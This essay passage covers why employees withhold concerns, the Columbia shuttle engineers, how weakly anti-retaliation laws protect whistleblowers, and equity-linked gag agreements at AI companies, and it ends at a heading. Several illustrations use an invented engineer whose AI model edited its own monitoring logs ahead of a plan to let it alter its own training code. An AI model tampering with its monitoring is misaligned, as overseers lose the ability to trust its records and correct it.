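The effect of sanctions on confidential advice to the government is the least certain. Badash found that advisers kept working, but they could have done so while withholding objections that might have led to the loss of their clearances. Historians could look for this by comparing the same advisers' private letters and committee reports from before and after 1954. Bethe's support for a test ban shows that at least one prominent adviser still spoke openly.

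## Why employees stay silent and what makes them speak

Historians mostly have to infer why Cold War scientists kept quiet, but organisational researchers can ask living employees what they held back and why. These researchers have found that employees stay silent because they fear punishment, but also because they expect nothing to change, don't want to hurt a colleague, or have absorbed rules about what not to tell a boss.

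### The theory of organisational silence

Much of this research builds on a theory by Morrison and Milliken (2000), two management scholars at New York University. In *Organizational silence*, they used that term for when many of an organisation's employees withhold information about problems. They wanted to explain why whole workforces fall silent, rather than why one timid person does.

Morrison and Milliken begin their explanation of silence with managers. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the theory, they point out that people dislike hearing about their own mistakes, and that managers find such news less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees mainly look after themselves, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who think this way keep decisions to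 themselves, rarely ask for opinions, and show annoyance when they get unwelcome ones.

Employees then tell each other what they have seen and heard. They see only part of what managers do and hear about much of it second-hand, so they may conclude that speaking up is more dangerous or more pointless than it is. Suppose a woman criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Her colleagues may decide that she was passed over because of the criticism, and the story spreads even if the real reason was something else. A chilling effect can therefore begin even if nobody was punished.

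Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worse where top managers have worked together for a long time, differ from their staff in background, or sit above many layers of hierarchy. They based the theory on earlier research and did not test it.

### What employees say they withhold

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries, all of them part-time business students. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. About half the sample said they were generally comfortable speaking up, so many of these people had also kept something back.

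The interviewees most often stayed silent about a colleague's or boss's competence, which 37.5% of them mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked came next at 35%, and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. One man in financial services had watched his firm push out a co-worker for no clear reason. He thought he had a moral duty to act, "but in the end, I did nothing".

Interviewees could give several reasons for their silence. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking would be futile, and 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or promotion. The highest and lowest figures differ by only three people in a sample of 40, so the order means little, but employees clearly fear many things besides dismissal.

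Being labeled a "troublemaker" can seriously damage an employee's career even if no manager decides to retaliate. Colleagues stop sharing information and are slower to help, so the employee's work suffers. One woman said that after getting such a label "it's very, very difficult to get any work done". An employee who then loses a promotion would struggle to prove retaliation, because their performance really has declined.

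Some employees stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues rather than fear for themselves. A fifth of the interviewees worried about how speaking up would affect others. One would not go over her boss's head because she liked him and thought he would feel "like I am snitching on him". A promise of protection from retaliation would not have eased that worry.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. Several had become cautious after watching what happened to others, much as federal employees did during the loyalty investigations.

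Milliken and her colleagues recruited a small, fairly young sample from four management classes, using a raffle for a restaurant voucher. Interviews like these can establish that a motive exists, but they cannot measure how often it determines whether an employee speaks up.

### Rules that people stop noticing

Much silence may involve no weighing of risks, though an interviewer who asks why someone kept quiet invites them to describe a choice. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, on employees' taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. It identifies five such beliefs: that a boss will take criticism of a process personally if he helped to create it, that employees need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem, that they should not go over the boss's head,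 that they should not embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers.

People who follow such a rule may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, explain that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". People may bring these beliefs from childhood or earlier jobs, so a manager who has never punished anyone can still have a silent team. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, which covered 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, found that members of a team, or of a whole organisation, can share these beliefs.

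The rule about solid data is a particular problem for technical warnings, because an engineer who notices an early sign of danger rarely has proof and may need the organisation's help to get it.

### Safe teams and open managers

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Amy Edmondson noticed that it varied widely between teams at one hospital. A nurse on one team said she was never afraid to report a drug error, while a nurse on another said, "You get put on trial!" Psychological safety differs from friendliness, since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree.

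Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She surveyed 427 team members and asked outside observers, such as the people who received a team's work, to rate the teams separately. Members of the same team largely agreed about how safe their team was. Teams in the same company differed widely, so a company-wide average could hide a team in which nobody dares to speak.

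Members of psychologically safer teams asked for help, discussed errors and sought feedback more often. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in this behaviour between teams when members rated themselves, and 35% when observers rated them. Surveys may overstate the link, because people who like their team may rate everything about it generously. Even 35% is a strong result for research of this kind.

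Edmondson also proposed that people reveal errors only if they believe the team can use the information. The evidence was mixed. After she controlled for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own abilities did not help predict the members' ratings, but it did help predict the observers' ratings.

Managers influence these beliefs, though perhaps less than popular advice suggests. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain and studied 223 of its shift managers. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, and openness predicted this more consistently than an inspiring leadership style did, but the effects were small. Psych Safety's research guide entry, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, reports that managers' behaviour explained an extra 6% of the variation in how much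 people spoke up in the large survey. In a ten-month follow-up of the shift managers, it explained 2% after allowing for how much they had spoken up before.

Detert and Burris suspected these figures were near the lower limit, because an unhappy cook can easily get a job at another restaurant. A boss's openness may matter more to people whose skills tie them to one employer, such as Cold War weapons physicists.

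Direct supervisors and the leaders above them both affect employees' beliefs about speaking up. Detert and Trevino (2010) examined how in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, using 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. Staff who distrust the executives may therefore stay silent even if their team leader is approachable.

### Why outspoken employees can still hide things

Researchers used to disagree about whether silence is simply a lack of voice. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) tested this in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. The correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, so how much people speak up explains about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold.

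A person either speaks up or stays silent on any single issue, but can do a lot of both over many issues. Ines, the invented engineer whose model edited its own monitoring logs, might keep quiet about the logs while reporting a dozen minor faults a month, and her manager would think of her as one of the most outspoken people on the team.

Sherf and colleagues also found that voice depends more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, while silence depends more on psychological safety. According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, their meta-analysis drew on 162 papers. Of the variation in voice that the two beliefs explained, perceived impact accounted for 67% and safety for 28%. Of the explained variation in silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%.

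A six-month study that questioned the same people repeatedly gave similar results. Earlier beliefs about impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later beliefs. This makes it more likely that the beliefs influence the behavior, although an unmeasured factor could still affect both.

If these results hold, a company that visibly acts on suggestions will hear more of them, but may still not hear the concerns that are dangerous to raise. A company that protects people from punishment may reduce hidden concerns without getting many new ideas. The results are harder to reconcile with Milliken's interviews, in which a quarter of the people named futility as a reason for silence. Perhaps futility silences some people but does less to explain why some withhold much more than others.

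*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found that people who were silent more often or spoke up less had higher burnout, with an overall correlation of 0.36. Burnout was more strongly linked to staying silent than to speaking up less. Either could cause the other, since hiding a worry is tiring and a tired person may stop raising problems.

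Personality and a sense of duty matter as well as circumstances. In another meta-analysis, Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) found that personal initiative was the strongest predictor of speaking up among personality traits, and that a feeling of responsibility was the strongest among attitudes to work. People may therefore stay quiet about a problem, even on a safe team, if they think it is someone else's responsibility.

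### From everyday suggestions to grave warnings

Most of these studies compare questionnaire answers, often from one person who rates both the boss and their own willingness to speak. Results can weaken when someone else does the rating, as in Edmondson's study. Outside raters are imperfect too, since they cannot see what people hide from them.

Correlations also don't show what causes what. Employees who speak up may get to know their managers better and so come to see them as open. Experiments can help, but they are less common. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment, in which Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless contributes to silence.

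Most of the research concerns ordinary workplace matters, which makes it hard to apply to warnings about serious danger. A cook who suggests a better way to run the kitchen risks an awkward conversation, while an engineer who says that a launch could kill people may stop a major project and accuse senior colleagues of negligence. Even in ordinary settings, people who point out problems become more anxious, while those who make suggestions feel proud, according to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's later review of the field.

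A grave danger gives people more reason to speak and those in charge more reason to resist. Surveys of ordinary workplaces cannot show which effect is larger. Accident investigations provide evidence about warnings of grave danger, but investigators already know the outcome, and warnings that prevented a disaster get less study.

### The Columbia engineers

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The foam was up to 27 inches long and struck at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a teaching case by NASA (2011). By the next day, launch video had shown the impact but not the damage. On 1 February, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

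Some NASA engineers did speak up. Spaceflight Now, drawing on the official investigation, reports that engineers or managers asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center, was on the team of more than 30 people that assessed the strike. His *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011) reproduces an email in which he asked whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". He wrote that without better pictures, the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

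Shuttle managers refused every request. Paul Shack, an engineering executive, told Rocha that NASA was "not requesting any outside imaging help", CBS News reported. Rocha then drafted a much blunter message saying that the agency's judgement bordered on irresponsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*. He reminded his readers of NASA's "if it’s not safe, say so" posters. He never sent the message. According to a handwritten note on the draft, he instead discussed it with a colleague and his division's managers.

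On 24 January the assessment team reported that there was "no safety of flight issue", but warned that its analysis was very uncertain. Rocha still worried that damage could cause a tyre to explode during the descent. According to a NASA copy of his case study, he tried again to get pictures, this time through mission control, and equivocal emails to other parts of the agency only confused their recipients.

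In his account of what went wrong, Rocha describes emails that managers never answered, angry arguments that led to no action, and a team that asked "And who owns us?" and was never told whom it answered to. These are mainly problems of futility and unclear responsibility. He says little about fear of losing a job, though the shouting he mentions would also have made people hesitate to speak up. The engineers also faced the rule about solid data in its worst form, because they needed pictures to get evidence of damage but could not get pictures without that evidence.

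Senior managers held back too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes intense pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and NASA headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that nobody wanted to be the one to say, "We can’t make that date." Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended a review the previous autumn that accepted an earlier loss of foam as safe. During Columbia's flight she called that reasoning "lousy", but she had not questioned it at the review.

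Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew. But the engineers' experience shows that a person can speak up several times and then hold back the clearest version of the warning. A manager who read only the messages Rocha sent would have underestimated how worried he was.

After the accident, NASA gave its engineering director a seat on the team that managed shuttle flights. It also introduced anonymous forms at the team's meetings and let dissenters appeal as far as the head of the agency. Managers were eager to hear everything just after the accident, but by 2011 Rocha had noticed that they had become less eager and invited dissenting opinions less actively.

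### An illustrative rule for when to speak

A simple rule helps to show how fear and futility combine. It is an illustration, not a finding from these studies. An employee speaks up if

pB > qL

where p is the chance that someone heeds the warning, B is how much the employee values that, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is what the employee would lose from it.

Suppose Ines is deciding whether to warn the head of safety about the edited logs before Monday, when the company plans to let the model change its own training code. She thinks a warning has a 5% chance of delaying the plan and a 30% chance of damaging her career. She values the delay at 100 points and counts the damage as a loss of 100. Speaking up therefore has an expected gain of 5 points and an expected loss of 30, so she keeps quiet.

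| Situation | p | q | pB | qL | Ines's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 30 | Silence |
| Company halves the risk of retaliation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 | 15 | Silence |
| Company makes it likelier that someone heeds her | 0.20 | 0.30 | 20 | 30 | Silence |
| Company does both | 0.20 | 0.15 | 20 | 15 | Speech |

Ines would still stay silent if the company halved the risk of retaliation from 30% to 15%, though that would be a real achievement. If it changed nothing else, the company would have to cut the risk to below 5% for her to speak. Even perfect protection would give her no reason to speak if she thought she had no chance of being heeded. Writing a careful warning also takes time, so a very small chance of success might not be worth the effort even if she had nothing to fear.

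Higher stakes change the result. If Ines thought the model would certainly do grave damage on Monday, she might value a delay at 1,000 points. Speaking up would then be worth 50 points, so she would do it despite the original 30% risk. But if she thought the danger had only a one in ten chance of being real, the expected value of a delay would fall back to 100 points and she would keep quiet again. Similar uncertainty weakened the Columbia engineers' case, and only the pictures could have reduced it.

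The rule depends on what Ines believes about the risks, and she may be wrong. Milliken and her colleagues warned that frightened people remember information that confirms their fear, and so may exaggerate the danger. The chance of being heeded may also depend on who is speaking. MacMillan et al. (2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 employees to see whether an employee's rank and closeness to the leader affected how much attention the leader paid to messages about threats. A junior engineer and a trusted deputy could therefore reasonably make different choices from the same evidence.

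The rule also leaves out people who never consider whether to speak up because they have learned not to go over the boss's head. It treats loyalty only as another reason to stay silent, because speaking up would harm a colleague. And it counts only what matters to Ines. If the model could hurt thousands of strangers, their safety affects her decision only as far as she cares about them, while any damage to her career falls on her alone. Silence can therefore be sensible for her even when it is terrible for everyone else.

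## How well anti-retaliation laws protect people who report

Anti-retaliation laws forbid employers from punishing employees for certain kinds of reports. They mostly work after the fact, by letting a punished employee seek reinstatement or money. How much they help someone deciding whether to report depends on how common retaliation is and what a victim can realistically recover.

### How common retaliation is

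The best figures on government staff come from *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The report compares a 1992 survey of over 13,000 employees with a 2010 survey of over 40,000. Among people who had reported wrongdoing and whose identity became known, 36.9% in 1992 and 36.2% in 2010 said managers had punished or threatened them in the past year. In 2010, only 42.5% of those who reported wrongdoing said others knew they were the source. If nobody who stayed anonymous was punished or threatened, about 15% of everyone who reported was.

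Of about 400 people who described what happened to them in 2010, 63.5% said colleagues or managers had shunned them and 54.3% said they had been verbally harassed or intimidated. Half reported a poor appraisal, and 38.9% reported losing a promotion. Only 8.9% said their agency had fired them, but the survey went to current employees, so it missed people who were fired and had not returned to government. Federal law forbids retaliatory personnel actions such as demotions and bad appraisals, but it does not forbid colleagues from shunning someone, which was the most common complaint.

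Rates in private companies look higher and vary more. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a business ethics research group, asks American employees who reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. The share who said yes doubled from 22% in 2013 to 44% in the group's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), a later report by the group that drew its 2,845 respondents from online panels, gives rates of 66% for 2020 and 49% for 2023. The group thinks retaliation rises and falls with the amount of reporting, but its own figures fit this poorly, because 64% of people who saw misconduct reported it in both 2013 and 2023, yet the retaliation rate more than doubled. Changes in managers' behavior probably don't explain the whole rise and fall. Some of it may come from who joined the panels or how they understood the question.

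The choice of whom to ask matters even more. In 2021 only 6.5% of all federal employees had seen or experienced retaliation against a whistleblower, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023), but most federal employees had probably never reported anything. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. This group was only about 20 people, but they reported the kind of wrongdoing that can ruin a company. Their experience is therefore more relevant to an engineer with a grave warning than the experience of employees who report minor misconduct, such as a padded expense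 claim.

All these figures are based on what people believed. An employee may mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for retaliation, or never learn that they were denied a promotion because they reported. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and concluded that the context of a report may be the best predictor of retaliation. If so, even a spotless record may not protect an employee who reports.

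### What an employee has to prove

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud. Suppose Ines, an AI engineer, works for such a company and tells her manager that it is misleading shareholders about how well it monitors its models. Two weeks later the company fires her for copying internal files to her laptop, which she did.

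Ines has to establish four things, which Moberly, in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), sets out:

- She did something the law protects. She need only have reasonably believed that there was fraud, and telling a supervisor counts.
- The company knew about it.
- The company took an unfavourable action against her.
- Her report helped to bring that action about.

Her original warning, that a model had edited its own monitoring logs, would fail at the first step because it alleged no fraud.

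The last step is hard because the company has a second reason for firing her. Under many employment laws, including the federal ban on retaliation for discrimination complaints, an employee must show that the employer would not have acted "but for" the complaint. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she need only show that her report was a "contributing factor", one cause among possibly several. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway, a standard the Supreme Court has described as "highly probable".

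Suppose the jurors are sure that Ines's report played some part, but think there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for the files alone. She loses under the but-for test, because the report probably made no difference, but wins under Sarbanes-Oxley, because 60% is well short of highly probable. The contributing-factor test therefore matters most to people who also did something their employer could cite as a reason to fire them.

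### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray's case shows how long a dispute over this test can last. Murray wrote research on mortgage investments for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. UBS fired him in 2012, about two months after he complained and despite a recent strong review. The bank blamed a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs. Murray won at trial in 2017, according to Claims Journal (2022), but the Second Circuit federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors they must find "retaliatory intent".

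In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Court took retaliatory intent to mean something like animus, or hostility, and found that the statute does not require it, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employer violates the statute if it treats someone worse because of the report. A manager who likes Ines, and removes her only because her complaints upset an important client, still breaks the law. The ruling matters outside finance too, because about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

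In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court held that the factor "must actually cause or help cause" the firing, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Moberly quotes nearly the same words as the judge's from a 2006 decision by the Labor Department's own review board. The Second Circuit has a point about the language, since complaining may tend to get people fired without having caused Murray's firing. But the Supreme Court declined to hear his case a second time in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). Murray therefore had no award thirteen years after losing his job, even though he had won before a jury and the Supreme Court.

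### How claims usually end

Most Sarbanes-Oxley claims never reach a jury. They begin at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, which investigates and issues a finding. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. An employee can move the case to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days.

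Moberly examined every decision from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections, which scholars had called some of the strongest of their kind. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%, and judges did so in 6 of 93. Most employees lost before anyone decided whether their report had led to the employer's action. Some worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, or had reported a kind of fraud the law didn't cover. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline. Employees won 55.6% of the cases in which judges decided the question of cause, though few cases got that far. OSHA found for employees in only 10.7% of the cases in which it decided that question, and Moberly thinks it was misapplying the test.

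In 2010 Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days and extended the law to many private subsidiaries. OSHA's findings did not become more favourable. OSHA's figures for the fiscal years 2018 to 2023 give these outcomes for Sarbanes-Oxley claims:

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| The parties settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the claim | 466 | 58% |
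| The employee moved to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew | 83 | 10% |

Employees won 1.9% of the 475 claims that OSHA decided either way. This figure overstates how badly employees do, because about one claim in five ended in a settlement and others continued in court. Employers also have good reason to settle the strongest claims, which leaves OSHA with the weaker ones. Michael Delikat, a lawyer who heads an employment practice, told Treasury & Risk (2007) that many more disputes end before anyone files a claim.

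Poor investigation is another possible reason for the low success rate. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed a year of OSHA's retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws. About 80% of the investigations missed at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. A missed step may not change the result, but it makes a dismissal weak evidence that the claim lacked merit. A Labor Department proposal for fiscal year 2027 would leave OSHA with only workplace-safety retaliation claims, JD Supra reports.

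For government employees, long delays have weakened the right to appeal. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked enough members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and 3,793 cases piled up, according to PEER, a group that supports public employees in environmental agencies.

### What a legal remedy is worth in advance

When Ines weighed up whether to speak, her expected loss was qL, the chance of retaliation multiplied by what it would cost her. A legal remedy reduces this. If she has a chance w of winning a claim, and winning restores a share c of her loss, the average amount she gets back is wcL. Her expected loss becomes

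qL(1 − wc)

This example uses the earlier figures of a 30% chance of retaliation and a loss of 100 points. The values of w and c below are invented, though 0.2 is close to the share of recent OSHA claims that ended in a settlement or a finding for the employee.

| Protection | w | c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

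Weak protection barely changes Ines's position. When she thought she had a 5% chance of stopping the plan, speaking was worth only 5 points to her, so she would stay silent even under the nearly perfect law. If she had a 20% chance, speaking would be worth 20 points, and the good law would be enough for her to speak.

The share c can be low even for a winner. The jury awarded Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for other harm, according to Miller Nash. His legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice the total award. UBS would have had to pay those bills too if the verdict had survived, but without that rule Murray could have won and still ended up poorer.

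The formula leaves out the legal costs of losing. It also treats the chance of retaliation as fixed, though a law that employers fear should lower that chance. Sarbanes-Oxley showed little sign of doing so early on. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that its protections affected whistleblowing, but their data ended only two years after it passed.

Employees decide whether to report based on how well they believe the law will protect them, and many know little about their rights. In a 2010 federal survey, 74% of people who said their agency had explained those rights thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of people who said it had not. Agencies that train their staff may also treat them better, so training alone may not explain the gap.

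### Reinstatement, arbitration and contracts that buy silence

Retaliation usually comes much faster than the legal response to it. In one Ethics & Compliance Initiative survey, 72% of people who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their first report, according to the National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*. OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 60 days, but in 2005 it took 127 on average.

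If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that an employer retaliated, it can order interim reinstatement, which returns the employee to work at once, even while the employer appeals. EHS Daily Advisor reported that OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees whom the company had suspected of leaking information to the *Wall Street Journal*. For an AI researcher, reinstatement could restore access to the systems that caused the worry, which money cannot do. But it requires a finding of reasonable cause, which OSHA made nine times in six years. OSHA's rules also allow an exception for an employee who is a "security risk", which could matter where the work requires a clearance, since courts generally will not review clearance decisions.

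Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before someone the parties pay to decide. Employees typically agree to this when they take the job, before they have anything to report. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made these advance agreements unenforceable for Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Sayidali and colleagues count a ban of this kind among the best practices in whistleblower law, because companies use the clauses to keep disputes out of view. Even with a ban, the two sides can still agree to a confidential settlement.

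A contract can also keep someone from reporting. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce it without showing that anyone was silenced. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of no case in which the statement had stopped anyone from contacting its staff.

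This makes the rule unusually useful against a chilling effect, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. If Ines's contract barred her from telling a safety regulator about the edited logs, the rule would not help her unless the company had also misled investors.

Federal agencies must tell employees who sign a non-disclosure agreement about their whistleblowing rights. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found that the share of these employees who remembered receiving this information was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points lower in 2021 than in 2016, depending on the question.

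### Paying people to report

Some laws offer a reward as well as protection. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC's programme pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases. In the formula, a reward can raise c above 1, so that a successful whistleblower ends up better off than before. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, successful False Claims Act whistleblowers collected $46.7 million on average.

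Financial rewards seem to bring more reports. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Rewards are more likely in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. The difference remained after they allowed for other features of the industries, but something unmeasured about healthcare could still explain it. Research by Heemin Lee, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, suggests that state reward laws can also help deter fraud.

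Employees tend to say that money would not sway them. In the 2010 federal survey, only 16% said a cash award would be important in deciding whether to report, while 97% said danger to people's lives would be. They may have been sincere, but Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that what people say they would do and what they actually do correlate with different factors, so behaviour in real fraud cases is better evidence.

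The quality of the extra reports is harder to establish. An earlier version of the fraud study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), concluded that rewards improved detection "without increasing frivolous suits". A later Harvard Business School study found no support for the fear that rewards encourage baseless claims or lead employees to bypass internal channels, according to *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, by the law firm Constantine Cannon. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it had an interest in publicising that result, but the finding agrees with the earlier one.

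Whistleblower rewards suit reports of fraud much better than reports of danger, because the government pays them from money it recovers, and a warning that prevents an accident may leave nothing to recover.

### Poor performers and false claims

Employers object that strong protection helps people who do not deserve it. Delikat argued that some self-described whistleblowers are simply disgruntled or dismissed workers who want to make trouble. An engineer who expects to be dismissed could file a complaint first and then call the dismissal retaliation.

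UBS made a version of this argument to the Supreme Court, which replied that the second half of the test protects innocent employers. Under that half, the employer wins if it proves it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not complained. If the engineer's manager had recorded months of bad work and decided on the dismissal before Monday, the company should win. A manager who kept no records might not be able to meet the high standard of proof, and might keep a bad engineer to avoid a lawsuit. Despite this drawback, it is fairer to put the burden on the employer, because the employer makes and usually controls the records.

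The outcomes are little evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley is easy to abuse, since a worker with an invented grievance is unlikely to persuade OSHA. The 156 settlements may include both weak and strong claims that employers paid to end, but the totals do not separate the two.

Business groups also complain that rewards tempt employees to skip the company's own reporting system. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the reward at 10% for anyone who sues without reporting internally first. Telling the company has some merit, because companies can often fix a problem faster than a court can. But a person who reports internally reveals what they know to the people best placed to punish them, and most retaliation comes within weeks. The SEC's programme encourages internal reporting more gently. If an employee tells the company first and the SEC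 within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the earlier date, so they don't lose their priority for a reward by waiting for the company to act.

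## Dismissals, equity and gag clauses at AI companies

An AI company can deter dissent without dismissing anyone. It may control whether former employees keep their shares, what current employees can publish, and who can use the models that cause concern. Much of this power comes from contracts that people sign before they have anything to report. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That may be because more of its former staff have talked to reporters, so it does not prove that rival companies treat dissenters better.

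### Equity and the 2024 exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity vests in stages, and once vested, it has been earned just like last month's salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Its exit documents included a provision that could cancel the vested equity of people who refused.

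Such a promise is much broader than a duty of confidentiality because it covers true statements and opinions based entirely on public information. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had signed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. He later said he had expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the company should never have had the provision and called himself "genuinely embarrassed", according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*.

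Even if Altman's defence is true, it doesn't make the provision harmless. Suppose Ines, the invented engineer, leaves with vested equity worth $2 million and sees a 10% chance that the company will cancel it if she criticises a launch. Her expected loss is $200,000, and many people would keep quiet to avoid losing less than that. If everyone in her position signs and stays quiet, the company never has to cancel anyone's equity.

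OpenAI first said that it would stop taking equity from people who refused to sign, but those who had already signed were still bound by their promise. Later that summer, Altman said the company had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, CapEdge reported. Publicity seems to have brought about these changes within months, far faster than dismissed employees usually get help from the courts.

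### Confidentiality and control over publication

Employees still have a duty to keep secrets after a company removes its ban on criticism. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company had illegally issued restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to the Press Herald (2024). Senator Charles Grassley cited their letter when he wrote to OpenAI about its agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the agency's staff, covers the kind of conduct they alleged.

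Employees' accounts from that period show what such agreements could keep from the public. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress. Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

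The Press Herald also described reports that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May 2024 launch date, despite employees' concerns. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An outsider could not have determined which account was right by using the finished product.

A company can also limit what its researchers publish. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Some review before publication is reasonable, since a paper can reveal a design.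 But a researcher whose paper the company keeps delaying may stop writing such papers even without being punished.

### The Right to Warn letter

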